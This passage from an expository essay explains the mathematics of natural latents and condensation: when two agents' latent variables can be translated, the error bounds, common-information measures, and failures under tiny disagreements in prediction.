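Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice has a mediator and wants a guarantee that it can be translated for every possible Bob. One possible Bob uses X1 itself as his latent. This is allowed, because someone who knows everything about the left shoe can't learn more about the right one by looking at the left one again. For the guarantee to cover this Bob, Alice's latent has to be a function of X1. Another possible Bob uses X2, so her latent has to be a function of X2 as well. Her latent is therefore redundant, and a mediator that is also redundant is a natural latent.

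Redundancy ensures that Alice's variable can be translated, and this holds for "above 40" as much as for the exact size. The mediation requirement prevents her from choosing something trivial. Without it, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell, she could choose a constant, which every Bob can compute. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* combines the two requirements differently, describing a natural latent as both the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable.

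The guarantee only covers translation from Bob's latents to Alice's. If Bob's latent is the full description of the left shoe, he can compute Alice's latent, the shoe size, but she can't work out the shoe's scuffs from its size. Translation works both ways if both agents use natural latents. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so each agent's latent determines the other's and the two are isomorphic. For example, Alice might use European shoe sizes and Bob British ones.

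A latent that isn't natural may still be translatable for a particular Bob, most obviously if he has the same model as Alice, but she can't be sure of this in advance. In the process with two equally economical hidden generators, for example, Alice's hidden state is a mediator between past and future symbols, but neither the past nor the future reveals it. She therefore has no guarantee that it can be translated, and Bob's generator does not in fact determine her state.

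### Two batches of coin flips

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so the theorem needs a version with errors. The mediation error is the number of bits that one observable still reveals about the other after someone learns the latent. (It is also the KL divergence from the true distribution to one in which the observables are independent given the latent.) The redundancy error for an observable is the entropy of the latent given that observable. The uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M is at most the sum of these errors:

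H(R given M) ≤ mediation error of M + H(R given X1) + H(R given X2).

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives a bound of this kind from standard inequalities, roughly as follows. Once M is known, the information X1 gives about R is at most the information X1 gives about X2 plus the uncertainty about R that remains after learning X2. The first term is the mediation error, and the second is at most the redundancy error for X2. Some uncertainty about R also remains after learning X1, which adds the redundancy error for X1 to the bound.

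In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Before she starts, she considers every bias equally likely. Let R be the side that comes up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, and on average it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R. The average is this low because 1,000 flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, and only about 6 per cent of the possible biases are that close to 1/2. Those biases leave about 1 bit of uncertainty each.

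The bias is an exact mediator between the batches, so the theorem implies that it nearly determines the majority. Allowing a redundancy error of 0.058 bits for each batch bounds the remaining uncertainty about the majority at about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so counting the error once is enough, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

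The same theorem applies to Bob's urn, because his count of the balls after the first 1,000 flips is a mediator between the two batches. Suppose Alice rounds her bias to "favours heads" or "favours tails". Each batch leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the rounded bias, so by the theorem Bob's count leaves at most about 0.08 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04. He can translate just by checking whether the urn holds more heads balls or more tails balls. If Alice instead sorts the bias into ten equal ranges, she starts with 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the range, and Bob's count reduces that to about 0.31.

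Neither the majority nor the exact bias is close to being a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority in the first batch leaves about 2.9 of them unexplained. The exact bias explains everything the batches share, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. A rounded bias is a compromise between the two, and how good a compromise is possible depends on the observables.

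### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, as the sizes of the two shoes do, and X1 and X2 are independent given the value of that function. If both conditions hold, that value is a natural latent.

One can picture this by drawing a dot for every possible left shoe and every possible right shoe, with a line between any two that could share a box. The dots fall into separate clusters, one for each size. A redundant variable must have the same value throughout a cluster, because two shoes joined by a line can occur together and must then determine the same value. So the most detailed redundant variable is which cluster the shoes belong to. It is a natural latent if the two shoes are independent within each cluster.

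Information theorists studied both requirements in the 1970s, when they asked how much two variables have in common. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) introduces the problem with two sets of pictures, one of an airplane against a blue sky and the other of a unicorn against a blue sky. It seems natural to measure what the sets have in common by the number of bits it takes to describe the sky. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner proposed to make this precise by measuring the entropy of the largest redundant variable. In 1975, Aaron Wyner proposed instead to measure the smallest amount of information about the observables that a mediator can carry.

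The mutual information of X1 and X2, the number of bits that each reveals about the other, lies between these two quantities. The Gács-Körner information can't be larger, because a redundant variable contains only what both observables reveal, and Wyner's can't be smaller, because a mediator has to explain everything they share. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, an exact natural latent exists if and only if all three quantities are equal. Karakasis and Saad (2026) observe in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that the classical quantities measure how much two things have in common but don't identify what it is. The natural latent does identify it when the three quantities are equal.

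A little noise can destroy exact equality. Suppose the factory makes only two sizes, in equal numbers, and a worker picks the right shoe's size at random in one box out of a hundred. Every combination of sizes is now possible, so the two clusters merge into one. The Gács-Körner information drops from 1 bit to zero, while the mutual information drops only from 1 bit to 0.955. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) contrasts the Gács-Körner information, which can jump in this way, with Wyner's, which changes continuously.

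The careless worker has little effect on the approximate theory. The left shoe's size is still an exact mediator, and the right shoe leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. If Bob's latents explain the dependence between the shoes, he can still work out the left shoe's size almost perfectly.

### What the approximation costs

Some observables share information but have no exact natural latent. For example, the heights of fathers and their adult sons have a correlation of about 0.5. Suppose they are jointly Gaussian, and Alice looks for something she could compute from either height alone. Every combination of heights is possible, so a function of the father's height that always equals a function of the son's has to be constant. But a constant doesn't explain why tall fathers tend to have tall sons, so it isn't a natural latent.

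For Gaussians with a positive correlation ρ, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)), or about 0.21 bits for the heights' correlation of 0.5. The simplest mediator is a hidden family factor W. As *Wyner's Common Information* (2013) shows, one can write each height, in standardized units, as √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) N, where N is noise that is independent for father and son. This mediator carries ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) bits, a formula that *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) also gives. For the heights, that is 0.79 bits, nearly four times the mutual information.

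*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out what this excess does to Alice's latent. Define the remainder for the father's height as what the son's height would still reveal about the latent to someone who already knows the father's, and the other way round for the son's. For any latent and any two observables, Gaussian or not,

sum of the two remainders = information the latent carries − mutual information + mediation error.

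So if Alice explains all the dependence between the heights, the remainders add up to at least 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 bits. With the family factor, each remainder is 0.29 bits, which is more than the 0.21 bits the two heights share. She can reduce the remainders by leaving some of the dependence unexplained. The last column below gives the best balance, where the mediation error and both remainders are equal.

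| Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Simplest exact mediator (bits) | Remainder for each observable with that mediator (bits) | Smallest balanced error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Surprisingly, the errors grow as the observables become more alike. The remainder approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, then drops to zero when the observables are identical. We can see where the half bit comes from in the coin example. If Alice has seen one long batch of flips, a second batch of the same length halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are.

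I don't think this makes natural latents useless, but it changes what "approximate" can mean. Longer batches increase the amount of shared information, so the errors become small by comparison, but they don't go to zero. At a correlation of 0.99, the balanced latent accounts for 2.6 of the 2.8 bits that the observables share. At 0.5, the observables share much less, and the latent misses about two fifths of it. Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy error is never smaller than the remainder, so their definition doesn't avoid these limits.

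They hardly matter for temperature. Wentworth and Lorell divide a gas in equilibrium into chunks, each small compared with the container but large compared with a molecule. One chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so the temperature is close to redundant. It is also close to a mediator, because molecular motion is chaotic and the detailed states of two distant chunks are therefore nearly independent given the temperature. A few cubic centimetres of air contain about 10²⁰ molecules, enough to fix the temperature to roughly one part in ten billion. That is about 33 bits of information, so half a bit is negligible by comparison. If Alice rounds the temperature to the nearest degree, she will almost always get the same answer from either chunk, and from the latents of any Bob who can explain why the chunks resemble each other.

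Most things have many features, some more widely shared than others. *Introduction*, the first post in the same series on Gaussian latents, previews a result that the best approximate latent keeps the features that are strongly correlated between the observables and completely drops the weakly correlated ones. If that holds beyond Gaussians, two observers with less and less in common would lose shared concepts one feature at a time. This is only a suggestion, because, as the post notes, the world isn't even approximately Gaussian.

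### Latents with noise of their own

A latent can also contain noise unrelated to the observables. Suppose Alice's latent consists of the shoe size and the result of a private coin toss. It is still a mediator, and someone who has seen one shoe learns nothing further about the latent from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this a stochastic natural latent, as opposed to a deterministic one, which the observables determine. But Bob can't compute the result of the coin toss. According to *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, he can use his latents to calculate only the probabilities of the values of Alice's latent, and even this requires assuming that the two agents' latents are related only through the data.

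When the conditions hold exactly, Alice can discard the coin toss and keep the size. It is much harder to prove that something similar works when they hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports further failed attempts, along with numerical evidence for the conjecture, and suggests that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

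*Redux* (Lorell, 2026), published in August 2026, proves that for any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent whose mediation error and two redundancy errors add up to at most a constant times the same sum for the stochastic latent. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with the help of AI models. The constant was 1,771 at first, and contributors to the discussion soon reduced it to 698 and then to 96. It can't be lower than about 1.95. Another contributor used an AI model to prove a version for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on the number.

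The theorem is still weak in practice because its constant is 96. If a stochastic latent has errors of 0.01 bits in total, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 0.96 bits. But a latent that always takes the same value also achieves that if the observables share less than 0.96 bits of information, since its only error is the dependence it leaves unexplained. Lorell expects the true constant to be around 2, which would make the guarantee far more useful.

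It also matters that the theorem adds the errors together, because a deterministic latent that explains at least as much as a stochastic one can't always keep its redundancy errors within a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. The AI model Claude Opus 5 supplied an example. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and X2 a copy of it that is sometimes wrong. A stochastic latent records X1 with a probability of 1 per cent and is otherwise blank. It explains slightly more than a constant latent does, with very small redundancy errors. A deterministic latent that explains at least as much has to distinguish some outcomes from others every time, and its redundancy errors are at least a hundred times larger. Lowering the probability below 1 per cent can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

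### Must Bob's latents explain everything?

The guarantee requires Bob's latents to be a mediator, which means that the two observables are independent given the latents. This only has to be true in Bob's own model, even if that model is wrong about the world. A real agent's latents may not explain all the dependence between the observables. If Bob's latents leave 0.3 bits unexplained, the bound on his uncertainty about Alice's latent increases by only 0.3 bits.

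Many agents also satisfy the assumption without trying to explain anything. Suppose Bob looks at the left shoe, forms some internal state, and predicts the right shoe from that state alone. If his predictions are as good as the left shoe allows, the left shoe gives no further information about the right one once the state is known, so the state is a mediator. Bob's urn is an example, but only after he has seen the first batch, because its contents before the first flip explain nothing.

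A more serious worry is that the guarantee may be too weak. Bob can use X1 as his latent, so Alice can be sure only that he could compute her latent from something at least as informative as the raw data. If Bob stores a photograph of every left shoe, he satisfies the theorem, although he may never have thought about size. Entropy also doesn't measure how much computation a translation takes. Suppose two letters contain the same message, encrypted with different public keys. The message is a natural latent over the two letters, since each ciphertext determines it and the letters have nothing else in common. But without the private keys, neither Alice nor Bob could read it in a reasonable time.

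### Who divides up the observables?

The theorem takes the division into X1 and X2 as given, and the natural latents depend on it. Suppose Alice and Bob divide the same data about the shoebox differently, so that X1 is the sizes of both shoes and X2 is the scuffs on both. X1 and X2 are then independent, so a constant is a natural latent and the size is not.

The coin raises a similar problem. If every flip is a separate observable, the bias is far from redundant, because one flip reveals very little about it. For many observables, *Minimal motivation of natural latents* uses a weaker condition, that the latent can be recovered when any one observable is left out. The argument is similar to the one for two observables, because Bob could use all the observables but one as his latent. The bias roughly meets this condition, since any 999 out of 1,000 flips give nearly the same estimate. But Wentworth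 and Lorell's error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, and they recommend grouping the flips into two halves.

They usually think of X1 and X2 as separated in space or time, and sometimes the physics suggests how to divide them. Suppose someone puts a drop of dye into one of two sealed tanks of water. Let X1 be the state of the water now and X2 its state tomorrow. By then the dye will have spread evenly through its tank, so the only information the two states share is which tank the dye is in, and this is the natural latent. If X2 were the state a second from now, the two states would also share information about the drop's position within the tank.

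Even then, both agents have to accept the division and agree on the predictions. (A small disagreement can sometimes make the theorem fail badly, which Wentworth and Lorell call the tiny-mixtures problem.) If Alice divides the shoebox into left and right while Bob divides it into sizes and scuffs, she will use size as her latent, and he will have nothing for a latent to explain. He can predict every box as well as she can without any latents, so there are none for her to compute the size from.

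## When do whole systems of concepts correspond?

Natural latents let us compare one variable at a time, such as the size of a pair of shoes. But most agents know about many things that overlap in different ways. The weather affects every garden in a village, a tall hedge affects the two gardens beside it, and each garden has its own soil. An agent who knows all this has some latents that bear on many observables and others that bear on only one or two. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published condensation, a theory of when two such systems of latents correspond as wholes.

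### Storing answers to many questions

The theory begins with the problem of how Alice should store what she knows so that she can answer a question about any small set of observables by consulting only a few entries.

In the review *Condensation*, Demski (2025) describes an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, regardless of how much shelf space or thinking by the clerk this takes. Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. If each subject has its own notebook with a chapter on differential equations, a visitor who asks about both subjects gets that material twice. If one notebook covers everything, a visitor who asks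 about one subject also gets the text on the other. It is best to put differential equations in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects.

Ordinary compression doesn't lead to this arrangement. If sunny, cloudy and rainy days are equally common, each day carries about 1.58 bits, so the shortest binary record of a year has to encode several days in the same digits, and nobody can look up one day without decoding others. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, compares condensation to memory management. An agent that can think about only a few things at once should sort its knowledge into pieces and retrieve the relevant ones.

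### The score of a question

In Eisenstat's theory, latents take the place of notebooks. A latent variable model has one latent for each non-empty set S of observables, written L_S, which contributes to the observables in S and no others. Many of these latents may be constants, which carry no information. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it, so details specific to one observable go into the latent that contributes only to that observable.

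A latent is above L_S if it contributes to everything in S and to something else besides. The conditioned score of a question about a set A of observables is

score(A) = sum of H(L_S given all latents above it), over every S that overlaps A.

Treating the latents above as known is fair because anyone who consults L_S must consult them too. The sum is at least the joint entropy of all the latents consulted. Those latents determine the observables in A, so the score is at least H(A), the joint entropy of those observables.

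*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from two, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Each word has an entropy of 2 bits, but one of those bits is the shared topic, so the three words contain 4 bits in all. The table shows how many bits it takes to answer each of four questions under five ways of storing the words.

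| Question | Entropy | Each word stored whole | Step by step | One latent for everything | Topic contributes to all words | Topic contributes to words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Word 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Only the model whose topic contributes to all three words reaches the lower bound every time. If the topic contributes only to words 2 and 3, the latent for word 1 has to include a second copy of the topic, and questions that span both copies take 1 bit more than the lower bound. So an agent needs the right latent, and that latent has to contribute to the right observables.

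### Thirty-six points in four clusters

*A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) applies the score to 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, which form two groups. Each point always belongs to the same cluster, but the positions of the groups and clusters are random. The shape of the clusters is also random, with either all of them round or all of them stretched along the same diagonal. Within a cluster, the points scatter independently around the centre.

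A model can predict the points one at a time, each from the points before it, as a language model predicts words. The first latent is then the first point, and each later latent is what the next point adds to the earlier ones. Answering a question about the first point requires no more information than that point's entropy. But the model predicts the last point from all the earlier ones, so answering a question about the last point alone requires all 36 latents, as much information as a question about the whole picture.

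Another kind of model draws a single random vector, which a neural network turns into all 36 points. The vector contributes to every point. This stores the whole picture efficiently, but answering a question about part of the picture takes as much computation as generating all of it.

The third model has one latent for the shape, which contributes to all 36 points. Two more give the centres of the groups, four give the centres of the clusters, and each point has its own latent for its scatter. A question about one point requires only four of these 43 latents, a question about two points in the same cluster requires five, and a question about two points from different groups requires seven. Gillen and Chiang find that this model comes much closer to the lower bound for most sets of points.

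It doesn't reach the bound, because the latents reveal more than the points do. The latents for one point give the exact centre of its cluster, whereas the point itself gives only an estimate. The point also reveals almost nothing about the shape, so if the three shapes are equally likely, a question about one point wastes nearly 1.6 bits on the shape alone.

A coin's bias does worse when each flip is a separate observable. Suppose Alice sorts the bias into ten equal ranges and makes the range contribute to every flip. Answering a question about one flip then takes about 4 bits, 3.3 for the range and 0.7 for the flip given the range, even though a flip contains only 1 bit.

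### When the score is perfect

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) divides the excess cost of a question into two parts:

score(A) − H(A) = D + H(latents consulted given A).

The second term is the uncertainty about the latents that remains once the observables in A are known. D is the KL divergence from the true distribution of the latents to one in which each latent depends only on those above it. Neither term can be negative, so the score reaches its lower bound only when both are zero.

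A condensation is perfect if this happens for every possible question. Theorem 5.10 in Eisenstat's paper shows that this is the case exactly when two conditions hold. First, each observable must by itself determine every latent that contributes to it. Second, each latent must be independent of all other latents except those below it, given the latents above it. The words in Kirchner's example meet both conditions, because any word determines the topic and the words are independent given the topic.

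Some observables have no perfect condensation. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, and a third observable records whether the results match. Any two of these observables are independent, but together they determine the third, so all three contain only 2 bits. In a perfect condensation, a latent that contributes to two observables must be computable from either one. Since the two are independent, the latent must be constant. Each observable would then need its own bit, and a question about all three would require 3 bits instead of 2. Demski notes that in some cases even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

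### What corresponds to what

Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables. Call a latent together with all the latents above it a stack. Then, for every set of observables, Alice's stack and Bob's stack determine each other (Theorem 5.15).

For a set of two observables, this follows from the theorem about natural latents. Either observable determines Alice's whole stack, so her stack is redundant. Bob's stack is a mediator, because in his model the two observables are independent given the latents that contribute to both. A mediator determines every redundant variable, so Bob's stack determines Alice's. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that Alice's stack determines Bob's.

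The same step works for three observables. Bob's stack for X1 and X2 determines Alice's stack for all three, since hers is part of what X1 and X2 share. Bob's latents for X3 also determine it. These two sets of latents are independent given Bob's stack for all three observables. A quantity determined by each of two independent variables must be constant, so once Bob's stack for all three is fixed, Alice's is fixed too.

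The theorem doesn't imply that individual latents correspond. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a latent for the topic of Kirchner's words, and each also stores one bit per word. Alice's bit is 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw". Bob's is 0 for "cat" or "saw" and 1 for "dog" or "hammer". Both condensations are perfect. But if Bob knows only that Alice's bit is 1, the word could be "dog" or "saw", so his own bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neither bit gives information about the other until the topic is known, and then each determines the other.

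Gillen and Chiang therefore treat the whole stack as the concept. This fits the example, since Alice and Bob both know which animal or tool the word names. It also makes the result weaker than it may sound. Only a latent that contributes to every observable must have its own counterpart, because it has no other latents above it.

Real condensations are rarely perfect, so Theorem 6.8 bounds the uncertainty about one agent's latent given a suitable collection of the other's. Suppose Alice has a latent for the centre of a cluster, and we pick two sets of points from that cluster. Given Bob's latents that contribute to both sets, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most the sum of three quantities. The first two are the uncertainties about the centre after seeing each set of points by itself. The third is the information that Bob's latents for one set give about his latents for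 the other, once the latents they share are known.

The theorem doesn't specify which sets to choose or how many. Larger sets give better estimates of the centre, but more of Bob's latents then contribute to all of them. So Alice can often get a more accurate translation by using a larger part of Bob's model. This allows for cases where some of what she stores in one latent is spread over several nearby latents in his.

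According to Demski, Eisenstat wanted a less absolute theory than Wentworth's, in which agents can have much in common without there being a single correct way to represent the world. The mathematics doesn't show this difference, because a perfect condensation of the observables, if one exists, is unique up to translation between stacks. But the agents still need to start from the same observables, called "given variables" because they may be concepts the agents already have rather than things they can see.

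### Natural latents as a special case

A natural latent gives a simple condensation. For a pair of shoes, the size contributes to both shoes, and the full description of each shoe contributes only to that shoe. The size is the only latent that contributes to more than one observable, so its stack contains nothing else. Theorem 5.15 then implies that if Alice and Bob both have natural latents, the two latents are isomorphic, which is the two-way result Wentworth and Lorell proved.

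One condensation can also contain many natural latents. For the points in a single cluster, the shape, group centre and cluster centre together include everything the points share, so together they are approximately a natural latent over those points. For all 36 points, the shape alone explains too little, because points in the same cluster also share a centre. Bundling every latent that contributes to more than one point gives a mediator, but a single point is nowhere near enough to recover the bundle. Recovering it takes all the points but one, so it satisfies only the weaker condition that *Minimal motivation of natural latents* uses for many observables. Condensation keeps the parts of such a bundle separate and shows how far two agents will agree about each.

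### Would an agent store its knowledge this way?

Demski mainly argues that an agent should organise its knowledge for the ways it will use it, and that different uses draw on different small parts of that knowledge. An agent with a perfect condensation doesn't need to know which questions are likely, because it can answer every question using as little information as possible.

Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, and the rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. If the clerk could choose which notebooks to fetch, the best library would have a separate, compressed answer to every combination of questions, with no shared concepts. Such a library would be enormous, so Demski suggests a theory that trades off storage space against the work of retrieval. That theory might lead to a similar account of concepts, but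 nobody has shown that it does.

The theory also doesn't explain how to find a good condensation. Thirty-six points have about 69 billion non-empty subsets, so an agent can't check them all. Kirchner tried a shortcut on small neural networks, including GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The method extracts yes-or-no features from a network's internal activity and makes each one contribute to the word positions it correlates with. Kirchner compared the resulting condensations with one that stores every word whole.

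Kirchner extracted the features mainly with a sparse autoencoder, which learns features of which only a few are active at a time, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. The autoencoder did better than PCA on artificial data with seven planted concepts, where it got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score, and on the openings of children's stories. PCA did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. With only four features, the autoencoder made detectors for single words, which together carry about 0.6 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify the word. PCA divided the words into larger classes, which carry much more information.

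So the score can be used to distinguish useful descriptions from poor ones, but Kirchner didn't test whether two descriptions with good scores agree. The results also depended on what counted as an observable. On random passages from the web, no method found anything worth sharing between word positions, perhaps because the fifth word of one passage has little in common with the fifth word of another.

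### Where one-to-one matching fails

In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser version, called almost perfect condensation. One must be able to nearly recover each latent from some minimum number of its observables, say five, given the latents above it, but a single observable no longer has to reveal every latent that contributes to it. There must also be few latents in total, and they must be nearly as independent as a perfect condensation requires. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* shows that low scores guarantee this recovery and independence, while the converse requires a stronger form of recovery.

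If the latents in both models also contribute to clearly different sets of observables, Eisenstat expects them to match one to one. If this is true of only one model, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If it is true of neither, each latent should still be determined by a few latents in the other model.

A random walk shows why a few-to-one match may be the best available. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each forward or backward with equal probability, and the observables are the positions after each step. Alice divides the walk at step 500 and uses the position there as her top latent. She then divides each half again, and so on. Bob does the same but starts at step 400. Given the position at a dividing point, the walk before it and the walk after it are independent, so the independence conditions of both models hold exactly.

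But Bob's top latent doesn't determine Alice's. If he knows only the position after 400 steps, his uncertainty about the position after 500 has a standard deviation of 10 steps. If one of his smaller latents gives the position after 550 steps, the standard deviation falls to about 6. He can improve the estimate further with even smaller latents, but no single latent of his corresponds to hers. Neither of them seems to have divided the walk in the wrong place.

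The theory has more trouble when there is structure at every scale. Suppose the observables are the colours of points in a picture of a tree. One latent describes the tree's position and rough shape, and another describes a branch. If the branch is tiny compared with the tree, Alice can work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch, so the two latents stay separate. But she may need to see a large branch to know the tree's shape, and then the latents are no longer separate.

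Some physical systems have no gap between scales. In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Near the critical temperature, regions of aligned atoms contain smaller regions pointing the other way, which contain even smaller ones. Physicists describe such systems with variables that average over larger and larger blocks of atoms, and they can choose the blocks in different ways. These averages are much like the latents of a condensation, but Eisenstat leaves open what the theorem implies about two physicists who choose different blocks.

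It is easier to construct clean examples of almost perfect condensation than to find them. In one of Eisenstat's examples, each observable is the sum of the rolls of two dice from a large collection, and the latents are the dice's unknown biases. Each die contributes to many sums, and different dice contribute to different sums, so the biases can be recovered and are well separated. Eisenstat calls the example artificial and would like more realistic ones.

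## What if the predictions are only nearly the same?

No two agents who learn from experience will give every outcome exactly the same probability. Two people have seen different things, and two copies of a neural network that start from different random settings end up with slightly different outputs. The theorems about natural latents and condensation allow for errors in the latents, but they assume that the agents' predictive distributions are equal. Whether a small difference in predictions causes only a small error in translation depends on how we measure the difference.

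### A channel that may or may not copy

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a counterexample for natural latents. A natural latent can be worked out from each observable alone and explains everything the observables share. In the example, someone sends a million random bits, X1, through a channel, which outputs X2. Alice is almost sure that the channel copies its input perfectly, while Bob is almost sure that it is broken and outputs random bits unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

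Alice's natural latent is the message itself. It explains why the input and output match, and she can read it from either end unless the channel is broken. She considers a break so unlikely that once she has seen the output, she has on average less than a billionth of a bit of uncertainty about the input. Bob's natural latent is a constant, because in his model the input and output share less than a billionth of a bit. Both latents are therefore natural to very high precision, even though Alice's carries a million bits and Bob's carries none.

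The KL divergence between their predictive distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. If the channel copies, Bob gave the result about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that Alice did, so he is about 50 bits more surprised. In general, if each agent gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻ᴹ and the message has N bits, the divergence is about M bits, the errors in the latents are about N/2ᴹ bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If M is 100, the message could have a quintillion bits and the errors would still be smaller than before. So no useful bound on the difference between two natural latents can depend only on their errors and the KL divergence.

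The proof for exact agreement fails here because it needs Bob to share Alice's certainty that the input equals the output. He would have to share it if he made the same predictions, but here he gives equality a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. In his model the message is far from redundant, so we can no longer use the theorem to determine whether his latents determine the message.

Fifty bits is a small difference only compared with a million. Alice considers something practically certain that Bob considers practically impossible, so saying that they nearly agree is odd. But their disagreement wouldn't last long. Suppose Bob compares the first 100 bits of the input and output and finds that they all match. The matches favour copying by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, which turns his odds of 1 to 2⁵⁰ into 2⁵⁰ to 1, the same odds Alice started with.

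If the disagreement is much smaller, Bob can usually guess Alice's latent from his mediator. By a standard inequality, if two predictive distributions differ by 0.01 bits, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most about 6 percentage points. So if Alice is certain that two observables reveal the same value of her latent, Bob gives at least a 94 per cent probability that they match. The two readings are independent given his mediator, and two independent quantities can't match more often than the most likely value of either one occurs. Bob can therefore guess Alice's latent correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. His average uncertainty in bits may still be very large, because a 6 per cent chance of knowing nothing about a million-bit message contributes 60,000 bits.

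### Should concepts survive a small disagreement?

Wentworth and Lorell regard the example as a weakness of natural latents, because 50 bits of evidence could turn Bob's model into Alice's and completely change his latent. Some readers of their post replied that concepts ought to change in such cases. One imagined a new paper with an experiment that decides between two rival theories of the brain's activity. Even if the paper is short, researchers who read it may describe the brain in different terms from then on. Another reader compared the example to a phase change, where a sudden shift is expected, but hoped that such points would be rare.

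Alice and Bob may also have more in common than their natural latents suggest. One of the replies points out that people with two incompatible hypotheses usually keep them apart and try to find out which is true, rather than look for a single set of concepts that fits a weighted average of the two. If Alice and Bob think this way, both understand what it would mean for a message to get through and for the channel to be broken. They disagree about which is the case, but people who share concepts often disagree like this.

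This is a good answer for agents that keep a list of hypotheses, but we can't tell from an agent's predictions whether it keeps one. Bob could make the same predictions by storing the input and giving a little extra probability to an identical output. He would then have no separate hypothesis about copying for Alice to recognise.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest choosing a different natural latent that changes less when the predictions change. They build it by resampling, or drawing a new value for each observable from its probabilities given the others. The new input is almost always a copy of the output in Alice's model, while in Bob's it is almost always noise and is a copy with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. The two resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they give about the channel. But the agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what each value of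 the latent would imply about the input and output.

Wentworth and Lorell later added a general bound. For n observables, the average divergence between the two agents' rules for drawing the latent is at most n times the divergence between their predictions. This is because the agents can't disagree more about one observable given the rest than about all the observables together, and there are n draws. For the channel, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits. They call the bound "mediocre" because it gets worse with every added observable, and suggest using only a few observables at a time. A resampled latent also contains noise of its own, so a translation can give only the probabilities of its values.

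Another solution is to judge both agents' latents by a single distribution, such as the true distribution of the environment. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* instead drops the comparison of predictions. Both agents compress the same data, and a short program can compute either agent's natural latent from the other's.

### Models that score their outputs

More precise results are available for a family of models that includes most language models. Such a model turns an input x into a list of m numbers, f(x), which is its last representation before the output. It also has a list of m numbers, g(y), for each possible output y. In a language model, x is the text so far and the outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each output a score, called a logit, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It then turns the logits into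 probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of y given x = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all outputs y′.

Suppose the only outputs are "cat", "dog" and "fish", and Alice's model represents each text by two numbers, a and b. Her lists for the three words are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The log odds of "cat" against "fish" are then a, and those of "dog" against "fish" are b. Bob's model represents the text by c and d, and his lists are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). To make the same predictions as Alice, he needs c + d = a and c − d = b. So c must be (a + b)/2, which roughly measures how much more likely a furry pet is than a fish, and d must be (a − b)/2, which measures how much more likely a cat is than a dog. Neither of his numbers matches either of hers, but the two pairs are isomorphic through a linear translation.

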